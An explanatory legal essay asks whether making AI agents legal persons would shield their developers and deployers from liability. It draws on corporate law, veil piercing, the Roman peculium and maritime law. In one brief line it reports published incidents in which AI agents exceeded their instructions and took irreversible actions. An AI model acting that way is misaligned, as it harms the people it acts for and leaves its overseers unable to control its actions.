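# Legal personhood for AI agents and whether it would shield developers from liability

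## What legal persons, standing and liability are

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Every human being is one, and so are companies, states and, in some countries, temples and rivers. Lawyers call non-human legal persons juristic persons. The American law professor Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 whether an artificial intelligence could become a legal person, and in 2017 the European Parliament considered a version of the idea for advanced robots.

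The current candidates for legal personhood are AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as buying goods, sending messages or running code with little human direction. Much of the opposition to making them legal persons is about who would pay for the harm they cause. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, warns that the people behind an AI system could blame the system itself when it caused harm, and that a claim against it would be worthless if it owned nothing. Those people are the developer, who builds or trains the model, and the deployer, who puts the agent to work. Whether personhood would shield them from liability depends on three easily confused questions: whether a victim can sue the AI, whether the AI can pay, and whether anyone else stays liable.

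### A bundle of powers

On the traditional view, whoever holds legal rights or duties is a person and everything else is a thing. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes most legal systems as drawing the line this way. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), finds this division too blunt. Slaves in the American South before the Civil War were property for most purposes, yet prosecutors could charge them with crimes and they could appeal their convictions. Welfare laws also protect animals in ways that look much like rights, although animals are not legal persons in most Western countries.

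Kurki's alternative, the bundle theory, treats personhood as a collection of separable legal positions. Some are passive, in that the holder need not be able to do anything: owning property, for instance, or having a representative sue on one's behalf. Others are active, such as making one's own contracts and answering for one's own wrongs. An infant has the passive ones only. Roughly, the main powers fall out like this:

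| Power | Infant | Adult of sound mind | Company | AI agent, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own property | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make contracts | Through a representative | Yes | Yes, through its officers | Not in its own name |
| Sue | Through a representative | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answer a lawsuit and owe damages | Rarely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suffer criminal punishment | No | Yes | In many countries, usually fines | No |

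A drawback of the theory, which Kurki admits, is that it leaves no sharp border between persons and everything else. For AI, this may be an advantage. A legislature could let software hold a bank account without giving it a vote or a right not to be deleted, and an all-or-nothing definition of personhood is poorly suited to such partial status.

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld pointed out in 1913 that a right in the strict sense always corresponds to somebody else's duty. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali's right to the money and Maria's duty to pay it are the same legal relation. A liberty places no such duty on others. Jane may look into her neighbour's garden, but the neighbour may put up a fence. Hohfeld used "power" to mean the ability to change these relations, as a shopper does by accepting an offer and so taking on a debt.

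A victim's right to compensation is always a right against a particular person or entity. If a legislature gave AI agents a duty to compensate the people they harm, victims would gain a right against the agent, but developers and deployers would still have any duty they already owed those victims. Cancelling that duty would require a further act by the legislature or a court. Whether that tends to happen in practice is a separate and harder question.

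Kurki makes a similar point by splitting AI personhood into three scales. The first measures how separate the AI's rights and duties are from its owner's. The second measures how freely it can use legal powers, including whether somebody can cancel its contracts afterwards. The third measures responsibility, and runs from the owner answering for everything the AI does to almost nobody else ever being responsible for the harm it causes. A legal system could set each scale independently, so an agent might hold its own money while its deployer still answered for every loss. Kurki notes that the agent would need some property before a duty to pay compensation meant anything.

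### Moral status and consciousness

Philosophers also use "person" in a moral sense, usually to mean someone who can weigh moral reasons and act on them, though some writers extend the term to any being that matters morally for its own sake. Consciousness, which means having experiences, is a separate property. Neither moral personhood nor consciousness determines legal status. A company is a legal person even though it feels nothing, and most places deny that status to dogs, which can suffer. Under coverture, a doctrine of English common law, a married woman's legal identity largely merged into her husband's, even though people recognized that she could still think.

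Chesterman distinguishes inherent reasons for creating a legal person, which concern what the entity is and what others owe it, from instrumental reasons, which concern convenience. Companies are legal persons for instrumental reasons. A state that made AI agents legal persons so that accident victims had someone to sue would also have an instrumental reason, and would not have to decide whether the agents feel anything. The lawyers Forrest and Caravello separate the two debates for the same reason in *The Personhood Predicament*, a June 2026 podcast episode, but allow that they could overlap if AI systems turned out to have some kind of awareness. The dispute over shielding developers is almost entirely about instrumental reasons.

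### Three meanings of standing

In loose usage, something "has legal standing" if it is a legal person. Strictly, standing is the ability to appear in court as a party. The two usually go together, but not always. An ordinary English partnership is not a legal person, yet its partners can sue and be sued in the firm's name. Being named in the title of a case is also little evidence of standing. The wine had no standing in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1828. As Alexander and colleagues explain, suits of this form let a court settle who is entitled to goods when the owner is absent or unknown.

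American federal courts also use "standing" in a narrower sense, to mean a sufficient stake in the dispute. The plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a court order would probably put right. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* in 1992. A company is a legal person and can be a party to a lawsuit, but if it sues over pollution in a river it has never used, a federal judge will dismiss the case for lack of standing.

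The stake test applies to whoever brings the case. Someone injured or cheated by an AI agent would normally pass it easily, but they could not name the agent as a defendant.

### Four kinds of liability

One example illustrates all four. A café owner uses an AI agent to keep her kitchen stocked. The agent orders an industrial descaler instead of a food-safe one, a barista runs it through the coffee machine, and it burns a customer's throat.

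A person is negligent when they owe someone reasonable care, fail to take it, and so cause that person foreseeable harm. If the agent had already ordered the wrong chemicals twice and the café owner still let it buy without checking its orders, she was probably negligent.

Strict liability is a duty to pay without proof of carelessness. Many legal systems impose it on people who keep dangerous animals. If a legislature imposed it on deployers of AI agents, the owner would have to pay the customer even if she had supervised the orders closely. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes whether to do so as an open legal question and raises the concern that deployers could not manage the liability without better ways to trace what agents do.

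Product liability falls on the makers and sellers of defective products, and in many countries it is strict. The customer would argue that a defect in the agent's software caused the bad order and that its developer should pay. In England she would probably fail. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published one on AI harms. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI inside a physical product such as a robot, but pure software is unlikely to count as "goods". The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the point.

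Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong, most often an employee's. If the café's manager approved the order without reading the label, the owner is liable for the manager's carelessness even though she did nothing wrong herself. She is not vicariously liable for the agent. *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the taskforce's reasoning that one party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and that an AI is not a legal person.

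Because of that last rule, personhood could sometimes make it easier to hold a deployer liable, contrary to the usual worry. An agent without personhood cannot commit a wrong of its own, so the customer cannot currently argue that the café owner should answer for it as an employer answers for staff. Personhood could make that argument available, but whether a court would accept it would depend on how the law creating the new status was written.

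The purchase is less of a legal problem. Chesterman notes that statutes such as the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already validate deals that electronic agents make, without recognising the agents as persons. The law treats the software as an extension of its user, so the café owner must pay the supplier for the descaler.

### Personhood without limited liability

The shield people usually associate with legal persons is limited liability, a rule separate from personhood under which owners lose at most what they put into an entity. Kurki gives the example of Mary, a vet who sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., to keep the practice's property and debts apart from her own. There is still only one vet, but there are now two sets of rights and duties. This separation determines which set a debt belongs to, but the law needs another rule to determine whether a creditor may turn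 to Mary when Mary Inc. runs out of money.

Partnerships show that an organisation's legal personhood does not determine whether its members are liable for its debts. Under the Partnership Act 1890, a Scottish firm is a legal person distinct from its partners, but every partner is liable for all the firm's debts. A creditor whom the firm cannot pay can therefore claim against a partner's house and savings. General partnerships in most American states work similarly. An English limited partnership is not a legal person, yet its limited partners normally risk only what they contributed.

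Kurki reports that scholars disagree about whether shareholders in the English and Dutch East India Companies, which date from 1600 and 1602, had limited liability. Some say limited liability arrived in the 1850s, and others say as late as the 1930s.

An AI agent could therefore be a legal person on the Scottish model. The café's customer would sue the agent, take whatever it had, and then claim the rest from its owner.

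### The position in December 2026

AI agents already do consequential work for the people and firms that use them. Blycha and colleagues describe agents that connect to an organisation's tools and data, deal with other organisations' agents, and choose steps towards a goal without a human approving each one. They also cite published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. Current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it.

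No court has held that an AI agent is a legal person. Alexander and colleagues surveyed the law and found that AI systems were classed as objects, not persons, in every jurisdiction that had ruled on the question. The best-known rulings come from cases involving Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who has asked patent and copyright offices to credit his AI systems as inventors and authors.

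In Britain, Thaler filed two patent applications in 2018 for inventions that he attributed to a machine called DABUS. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him in December 2023, in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*. Lord Kitchin said that DABUS "is not a person, let alone a natural person" (quoted in Law360, *AI Can't Be Patent Inventor, Top UK Court Rules*). Thaler then tried to name himself as the inventor. The High Court rejected that in September 2025 because he had earlier said that DABUS did the inventing, and on 21 November 2025 it refused him permission to appeal. He could still ask the Court of Appeal directly, and Lambert (2025), in *The End of DABUS?*, thinks that might not be hopeless, since one judge of that court sided with him in 2021. But that judge did not dissent from the finding that DABUS could not be an inventor, as the High Court recorded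 in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*.

American courts reached the same result. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor under the Patent Act, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision the next year. Thaler had also applied in 2019 to register a picture with his "Creativity Machine" as its sole author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, also a federal appeals court, found that the Copyright Act, read as a whole, requires a human author. The court reasoned that copyright belongs to the author at once, and a machine cannot own property. It also noted that the term of protection usually runs from the author's death, that transfers need a signature, and that joint authors must intend to combine their work. The judges added that none of these features was essential to authorship, since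 married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books when they could not own the copyright. The Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The Court can still take up human authorship in a later case.

In these decisions, judges were unwilling to apply statutes written for people to AI. The decisions are weaker evidence on liability than they first appear, because they depend on the meaning of "inventor" and "author" and not on personhood in general. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *Patent applications must identify human inventors*, observes that under the British ruling a non-human legal person cannot be an inventor either. A company would therefore have lost the same case, even though it can own property and pay damages. Under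 American copyright law, however, a company can count as the author of what its employees create. None of the Thaler cases concerned who compensates someone hurt by an AI system.

The supposed exception is Sophia, a humanoid robot from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted Sophia citizenship. Kurki found the legal implications, if any, extremely unclear and attributed the episode to marketing. Chesterman also calls it a publicity stunt and describes the robot as essentially a sophisticated chatbot with a silicone face. He thinks most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

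## How a company's debts stop at the company

Companies are the most common juristic persons, and the worry that an AI person would protect its developer comes largely from how companies already protect their shareholders. That protection has four stages: founders register a company, the company acquires its own property, the law limits what shareholders owe, and, if the business fails, creditors share whatever the company has left. Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer in Whitechapel, London, went through all four stages in the 1890s.

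### From registration to insolvency

In July 1892 Salomon, his wife and five of their children signed a company's founding document and took one share each, because the Companies Act 1862 required seven members. The company came into existence as soon as it was registered, and it then bought Salomon's business for about £39,000. He took much of the price in shares, which left him with 20,001 of the 20,007. He took £10,000 of the price in debentures, loan documents that gave their holder first claim on the company's assets.

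Strikes and a slump in the boot trade followed. Salomon borrowed £5,000 from Edmund Broderip, using the debentures as security, and lent it to the company, which soon failed to pay the interest. The company went into liquidation, and an official called a liquidator took charge of its assets to pay creditors in order of priority. After Broderip's share, about £1,055 remained, which Salomon claimed as owner of the debentures. The company also owed £7,733 to creditors without security, who would get nothing if his claim succeeded.

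The liquidator asked the courts to make Salomon pay the company's debts. The trial judge agreed, on the theory that the company was only Salomon's agent, and the Court of Appeal called the arrangement a scheme contrary to the purpose of the Act. The House of Lords reversed both in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (decided in November 1896 but dated by lawyers to its 1897 printed report), treating Salomon's motives as irrelevant. Lord Halsbury reasoned that if the company existed, the business belonged to it, and if it did not exist, it could not be anyone's agent. Lord Macnaghten called the company "a different person altogether from the subscribers".

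Salomon still lost heavily. His shares were worthless, and he brought his appeal as a pauper. But he lost only what he had put into the company.

Lord Herschell defended this result by saying that nobody has to trust a limited company, and that anyone considering it can look up the company's capital first. This is a fair answer to a leather merchant who sold to Salomon on credit, but it doesn't help a pedestrian run over by a company's delivery cart, who never chose to deal with the company.

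### Two directions of protection

Asset partitioning is lawyers' term for the separation of an entity's property from its owners' property. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) showed that it works in two directions. If Mary's veterinary company has £30,000 and owes a drug supplier £50,000, the supplier can take the £30,000 but not Mary's house. This direction is limited liability, which they call defensive partitioning.

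Now suppose the company can pay its debts but Mary personally owes a bank £40,000 that she cannot repay. The bank cannot seize the company's X-ray machine. At most it can take over her shares, and the company's own creditors are still paid first. Hansmann and Kraakman call this affirmative partitioning and consider it much more important than limited liability. A firm could in principle get limited liability by writing it into every contract, but it could not practicably persuade every owner's personal creditors to give up claims on the firm's assets. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) challenges this theory but acknowledges that it dominates business law scholarship.

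Hansmann and Kraakman, however, use "creditors" to mean people with unfulfilled contracts. Accident victims sign no contract in which a firm could limit its liability to them, so for them the limit exists only because the law imposes it.

A legislature could give an AI agent one of these protections without the other. For example, a statute could let an agent hold £100,000 and give the people it harms first claim on that money. If the deployer went bankrupt, its bank could not take the fund, and victims would be better off than they are today. They would lose out only if the statute also stopped them from claiming the rest of their losses from the deployer.

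Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire argue in *Evolution of Organizations* that affirmative partitioning is costly to establish in workable form, and that this helps explain why small businesses rarely formed separate entities in earlier times. An AI agent's fund would also need policing, because a deployer who could empty the account could leave victims with nothing.

### The Roman peculium

Roman law capped an owner's losses without creating a separate legal person. A master could let a slave trade with a fund called the peculium, which might include coins, stock or other slaves. A slave could own nothing, so the fund remained the master's property. If the slave failed to pay a trading debt, the creditor could sue the master, who owed no more than the fund was worth. If the slave owed a wine merchant 1,500 sesterces and the fund was worth 1,000, the merchant could recover only 1,000. The master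 could also deduct whatever the slave owed him, so if that was 300, the merchant got 700.

The cap had exceptions. A master who had authorised the deal owed the full price, and one who had profited from it owed up to the amount of his gain. Under a separate rule for injuries, the master had to either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim.

Chesterman reports that two writers on law and technology, Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo, see a model for AI in the Roman law of slavery, because a slave had no legal personality but could do more than an ordinary agent. Pagallo described the peculium, the property a master let a slave manage, as a sort of "proto-limited liability company". A similar arrangement for an AI agent would give people who deal with it a fund to claim against, and its owner would know the most he could lose. Chesterman objects that the long-discarded law of slavery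 is a poor foundation for such a proposal, and adds that legal systems can create similar structures today.

The peculium also shows that refusing personhood to AI would not necessarily prevent a liability shield. The master's liability was capped even though the slave was not a legal person. A legislature could likewise limit a deployer's liability to the balance of an agent's account and still class the agent as property.

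### Ten companies and twenty taxis

New York's taxi owners used companies to limit what accident victims could collect. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), a trial court inferred that the owners of one fleet had formed 150 companies for this purpose. Another judge called the practice common knowledge in *Boyle v. Judy Cab Corp* (1960).

The best-known case began when a cab owned by Seon Cab Corporation ran down John Walkovszky and severely injured him. According to his complaint, William Carlton was a shareholder in Seon and nine sister companies, each of which owned two cabs and insured each cab for only the legal minimum of $10,000. A law review note, *Corporations—Stockholders' Personal Liability*, describes Seon's cabs as heavily mortgaged. The companies' most valuable assets were probably their medallions, the city licences to run a taxi, but creditors apparently could not seize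 them.

Suppose that Walkovszky's injuries came to $60,000 and that each cab was worth $500 more than its mortgage. These two figures are hypothetical, but the insurance figure is real.

| Who is liable | Insurance | Value in the cabs | Walkovszky collects | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seon alone | $10,000 | $1,000 (2 cabs) | $11,000 | $49,000 |
| All ten companies | $10,000 | $10,000 (20 cabs) | $20,000 | $40,000 |
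| Carlton as well | $10,000 | $10,000 (20 cabs) | Up to $60,000 | None, if Carlton can pay |

The insurance stays at $10,000 because the policies on the other 19 cabs covered only accidents involving those cabs. Walkovszky could also sue the driver, but few cab drivers could have paid $49,000.

In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court ruled for Carlton by five votes to two. Judge Fuld wrote that people may form a company specifically to escape personal liability. Carlton did not have to pay just because the companies had too little money and carried only the minimum insurance, since the same reasoning would expose thousands of drivers who each owned one cab through a company. Fuld said that if the insurance minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. Walkovszky could still try to prove that the ten companies were really one business, which would make all ten liable,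 or that Carlton was running the cabs as his personal business and moving money in and out as he pleased, which would make Carlton liable too.

Keating dissented in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*. He thought the owners had deliberately kept the companies short of money and drained off their income. In his view, the legislature had required insurance to protect victims from drivers with no money, and could not have meant to shelter people whose profits would have bought better insurance. He would have made active shareholders pay when a company started with too little money to meet liabilities that were certain to arise.

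Walkovszky amended his complaint to allege that Carlton and the other owners were running the fleet in their individual capacities. In *Walkovsky v. Carlton* (1968), the same court let that claim go forward, though he still had to prove it at trial. His chance of holding Carlton personally liable therefore depended on how Carlton had handled the companies' money, and hardly at all on whether there was enough to pay victims.

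Legislators and regulators can raise the minimum insurance, as Fuld suggested, but it may not rise by much after inflation. NYC TLC's *Vehicle Insurance Requirements* (2021), from the city's taxi regulator, set a minimum of $100,000 per injured person for small livery cars and black cars. Inflation alone would have raised the 1966 minimum of $10,000 to about $84,000 by then. The regulator also required $200,000 of personal injury protection, though, which pays regardless of fault.

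If AI agents could be legal persons with limited liability, deployers could use the taxi owners' strategy at far lower cost. A deployer could run a thousand copies of one agent, each with its own small account, whereas a fleet like Carlton's needed two physical cabs for every company.

### When courts pierce the veil

Veil piercing is a court order making owners pay a company's debts despite limited liability. Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, found that courts pierced the veil in 40.18% of 1,583 reported American cases. The rate was 41.98% in contract cases and 30.97% in tort cases, which concern injuries and other civil wrongs. Most commentators had expected the opposite, since accident victims never chose to deal with the company. The difference arose partly because owners sometimes mislead the people they bargain with, and courts nearly always pierce the veil when they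 find that. Even with those cases excluded, courts pierced more often in contract cases than in tort cases.

Later studies cast doubt on Thompson's finding about tort claims. Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, studied 2,908 American cases and found that tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims. Dignam and Oh (2018), in *Disregarding the Salomon Principle*, found the same in Britain, where courts disregarded the company in 35.65% of 213 cases decided up to 2014. They cite an overall American rate of 48.51% from Oh's earlier work. But Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen (2015), in *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, concluded that American rates had fallen since Thompson's study, so the trend is unclear.

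None of these percentages is the probability that an owner will have to pay. Thompson cautioned that most disputes settle and that many decisions go unreported. Victims with weak claims may also never sue.

The kind of owner matters too. In Thompson's sample, courts pierced the corporate veil about half the time when a company had a single individual shareholder, and never in the nine cases that involved publicly held companies. Ordinary investors in a listed AI company would therefore face little risk of liability for its debts. When claimants tried to hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's debts, courts agreed in 142 of 386 cases, or 37%. A developer that put its agents into a subsidiary would be in this group.

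In *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil* (2025), Gevurtz examined more than 300 recent decisions in which American courts had pierced the corporate veil. In about three-quarters, the judges could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived creditors or siphoned off assets. In *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* (2026), Barnard and Oh used a classifier built partly on the AI model Claude to analyse 16,202 opinions, and found that thin funding and neglected formalities also matter to judges. Even so, a deployer that openly underfunded its agent, kept proper accounts and took nothing out would have a good chance of keeping its protection, because piercing is a remedy for abuse and underfunding may not count as abuse.

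### Liability that the company does not absorb

Victims can sometimes hold a shareholder liable without piercing the veil, because limited liability protects shareholders only from the company's debts. Thompson quotes the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for American state laws, under which a shareholder may become personally liable "by reason of his own acts or conduct".

A company's officers can be personally liable for wrongs they commit on its behalf. In *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping* (2002), the House of Lords held a managing director liable for deceit after he used false shipping documents to obtain payment for his company. It was no defence that he had lied for the company. It can be harder to hold an individual liable for carelessness. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), the Lords held that a director was not liable for his company's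 negligent business advice, because he had not personally accepted responsibility towards the customers. On this reasoning, an executive who lied to customers about an AI agent's safety could be personally liable, but one who merely ran the company that built it usually would not be.

A parent company can also owe victims a duty of its own. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers alleged that a copper mine had polluted their water. They sued both the subsidiary that owned the mine and its London-based parent, Vedanta. The UK Supreme Court held that they had an arguable case against Vedanta. Whether it owed them a duty depended on how far it had taken over, supervised or advised on the running of the mine. Vedanta's published statements about overseeing environmental standards across the group supported the villagers' case. The court decided only that the case could go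 ahead in England, and the parties settled in 2021 with no admission of liability.

The villagers did not need to pierce the corporate veil, because they accused Vedanta of carelessness in its own conduct. The same argument could work against AI developers. A developer that updates an agent, monitors it and can switch it off has closer control over it than most parent companies have over a mine, and would keep that control if the agent became a legal person. Only a rule that cancelled the developer's own duty would defeat such a claim.

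Companies can also commit crimes. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its staff had given to customers. The jury had also convicted the responsible manager, because a company's guilt does not excuse the people who took part. In practice, though, prosecutors may charge only the company. The Californian utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a 2018 wildfire and was fined about $3.5 million, but prosecutors charged no individual. The law did not shield PG&E's managers, but it can be difficult to prove that any one person in a large organisation committed the crime. The same difficulty would arise in a company that builds AI agents.

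### Rights granted for commerce

In the United States, corporate personhood began as a commercial convenience but has spread well beyond commerce. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a critical report for the Institute for Family Studies, notes that early American business corporations had only the powers in their charters. In 1886 the Supreme Court decided a tax dispute, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*. The court reporter's summary recorded the Chief Justice as saying that all the justices thought the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection applied to corporations. Congress had proposed that amendment after the Civil War, mainly to protect freed slaves. The judgment rested on a narrower point of state tax law, but later courts cited the case as though it had settled the constitutional question.

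Companies later gained other rights. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Court held five to four that the government may not restrict companies' independent spending on political speech. In 2014 it let closely held companies claim religious exemptions under a federal statute.

Some constitutional rights directly reduce what a company must pay. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a buyer had won $2 million in punitive damages because BMW sold him a repainted car as new. The Supreme Court found the sum so excessive that it violated BMW's right to due process.

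Companies have gained only some of the rights that people have. They cannot vote, and since 1906 the Court has denied them the privilege against self-incrimination. *Citizens United* also relied partly on the idea that companies are associations of citizens, which would not fit an AI agent with no members. Ehrett still expects lawyers to argue by analogy from companies to AI. He thinks the most straightforward route is to treat what an AI system writes as the protected speech of the company behind it. The chatbot company Character.AI raised a free speech defence after parents sued it over their son's suicide, and that defence did not require its chatbot to be a legal person.

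American legislators could make an AI a legal person only so that it can hold money and be sued, and give it no other rights by statute, but they could not stop a later court from deciding that the Constitution gives it more.

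## How a ship can be sued and its owner's loss capped

In the United States, England and many other countries, people can sue a ship, though this has not given ships rights such as free speech. Lawyers call this an action in rem, Latin for "against a thing", as opposed to an action in personam, which is against a person. Maritime law separately caps what shipowners pay after an accident. Anyone who uses ships as a model for AI agents needs to say which rule they are borrowing, because the action in rem helps victims while the cap protects owners.

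### From collision to court sale

Suppose a freighter hits a fishing boat outside a harbour. The fishing boat's owner immediately acquires a maritime lien, a claim on the freighter itself that continues even if somebody else buys the ship. To enforce the lien, he asks a court to arrest the freighter. A court officer serves a warrant on the ship, and after that nobody may move it.

The freighter's owner can get it back by coming to court and posting security, usually a bank guarantee or a letter from an insurer. But Corcione (2013), in *Bring the vessel to court*, explains that an owner who appears in an English court becomes personally liable, so the claimant can pursue the owner's other property if the ship is worth less than the claim. If the owner stays away, the claimant can recover only from the ship. The court sells it, claims against the ship become claims on the proceeds, and the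 claimants are paid in order of priority.

The order varies between countries, but court costs usually come first, followed by crew wages, salvage and collision damage, and then mortgages. If the freighter sold for $10 million, the result might be:

| Claim | Owed | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Court costs | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Crew wages | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Collision damage | $6 million | $6 million |
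| Bank's mortgage | $7 million | $3 million |

The collision victim is paid before the bank, whereas in a company's insolvency the bank is normally paid first, just as Salomon's debentures ranked ahead of the boot company's trade creditors.

The procedure dealt with owners who were abroad or unknown. A foreign ship might stay in port for two days, and its owner might never enter the country. Corcione quotes the English judge Sir George Jessel, who observed in 1881 that a claimant could win judgment against a ship without anyone naming a person at any stage.

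A country can get this benefit without treating the ship as a defendant. French courts also arrest ships, but they treat the ship as the owner's property and the owner as the party to the case.

### Whether the ship is the wrongdoer

American judges went further and treated the ship as the offender. In 1840 the brig Malek Adhel left New York on an ordinary trading voyage, and its captain, Joseph Nunez, began attacking other vessels without the owners' knowledge or authorisation. In *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the US Supreme Court still upheld the forfeiture of the brig, though not of its cargo. Justice Story wrote that the law treated the vessel as the offender whatever its owner had done, because there was no other adequate way to suppress such wrongs or compensate victims. He quoted an earlier judge, John Marshall, who had conceded that "inanimate matter can commit no offence"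 but pointed out that a crew puts the ship in motion.

*Malek Adhel* concerned piracy, and the government and the captors stood to gain from the forfeiture. *The China* (1868) is closer to the AI problem because it concerned compensation for an accident. New York law had compelled a foreign steamship to take a local pilot, who caused a collision. English courts would not have held the ship liable, reasoning that the owner was not responsible for a pilot the state had forced on him and that the ship could not be liable if its owner was not. The Supreme Court held the ship liable, noting that the pilot would often be unable to pay, especially when the damage was greatest.

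Treating the ship as the wrongdoer increased what victims could collect. The owner still bore the loss because it was his ship, but victims did not have to prove that he had done anything wrong. The economic effect is close to strict liability up to the value of the ship. A legislature could get much the same result for AI by making deployers strictly liable up to a fixed sum, without making the agent a legal person.

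The House of Lords rejected the idea of the ship as defendant in *The Indian Grace (No 2)*, decided in October 1997 and usually dated 1998, after the printed report. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd* describes the dispute. A fire broke out in one hold of a ship carrying munitions from Sweden to India. The cargo's owners sued the shipping company in India over the part that never arrived, then brought an action in rem in England for damage to the whole cargo. An English statute bars a second lawsuit between the same parties over the same matter. The cargo owners argued that the parties differed, because the first defendant was a company and the second was a ship. The Lords held that the shipowners were the real defendants in both lawsuits, so the statute applied.

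Corcione objects that Lord Steyn, who gave the leading judgment, excluded the maritime lien from his analysis. This is a serious gap because the victim of a collision can have the ship arrested even after it is sold to someone who had nothing to do with the accident. That is hard to explain if the action is really against whoever was at fault. Still, most of the world has managed without the American theory, and Corcione reports that the United States is virtually alone in keeping it.

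### The cap on what owners pay

An early version of the cap came from the same body of law. The Court recounted in *The China* that medieval maritime custom let an owner escape further liability by abandoning the ship to the creditors, much as a Roman master could hand over a slave who had injured someone. Congress passed the Limitation of Liability Act in 1851, partly to help American shipowners compete with British ones, who already had a cap. The Act limits an owner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident, plus the voyage's earnings.

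Because the cap is based on the ship's value after the accident, a worse wreck produces a lower cap. When the Titanic sank in 1912, almost all that remained was its lifeboats and the money from fares and freight. Its owner asked an American court to cap its liability at about $92,000, against claims of more than $16 million. The Supreme Court ruled in 1914 that a British company could use the American statute, and the claimants later settled for about $664,000, seven times the proposed cap but only about 4% of their claims. Congress has since required larger funds for deaths and injuries on seagoing ships.

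The container ship Dali survived its accident, so the proposed cap was much higher. On 26 March 2024 it lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six construction workers. Within days, the owner, Grace Ocean, and the manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to limit their liability to about $43.7 million. Maryland officials estimated that a new bridge would cost $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *Settlement reached in shipping crash that destroyed Baltimore's Key Bridge*.

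The companies have paid, or agreed to pay, far more than the proposed cap. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit* (2024) announced a payment of $101.98 million, close to the full amount claimed, for federal costs such as clearing the channel. Maryland's insurer settled for $350 million, and in May 2026 Maryland itself settled for $2.25 billion, about 51 times the cap. According to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026), the state examined the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and concluded that it could not get more from them. The companies' ability to pay seems to have mattered more than the cap.

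No court has ruled on whether the companies were entitled to the cap. A trial on that question was due to start on 1 June 2026, but the judge postponed it indefinitely after the bereaved families and most other claimants had settled (The Maritime Executive, *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle*, 2026). On 25 August he dismissed most of the remaining claims on a different ground, applying a 1927 Supreme Court decision that bars people from recovering purely financial losses when the accident damaged somebody else's property (Simpson, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, 2026). Dockworkers who had lost work got nothing from the ruling, but Baltimore may still claim for a damaged water main. The same rule could prevent some victims of an AI agent from recovering their losses, whether or not the agent was a legal person.

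The case against the ship's owner and manager also didn't rule out claims against its builder, whose position resembles that of an AI developer. Federal investigators traced the blackout to a loose signal wire and found the builder, Hyundai Heavy Industries, partly at fault. Maryland still intends to sue it. Grace Ocean and Synergy also sued Hyundai, and after a judge threw out their claim, they asked an appeals court to revive it, according to Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told*.

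### Losing the cap, and getting around it

Under the American statute, owners lose the cap if they had "privity or knowledge" of the fault that caused the accident, which roughly means they knew or should have known about it. For a company, that usually depends on what its managers knew. Federal prosecutors have charged Synergy and one of its superintendents with crimes over the operation of the Dali, and lawyers for Baltimore argue that a conviction would rule out the cap.

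Many other countries follow a 1976 convention that bases the cap on the ship's size, so the cap does not fall to the value of the lifeboats when a ship sinks. In exchange, the convention makes the cap much harder to break. The claimant must prove that the owner personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly while knowing it would probably happen.

A deployer that had ignored warnings about its AI agent could easily lose an American-style liability cap, but it would probably keep one modelled on the convention unless a victim could show that the deployer had actually expected the harm.

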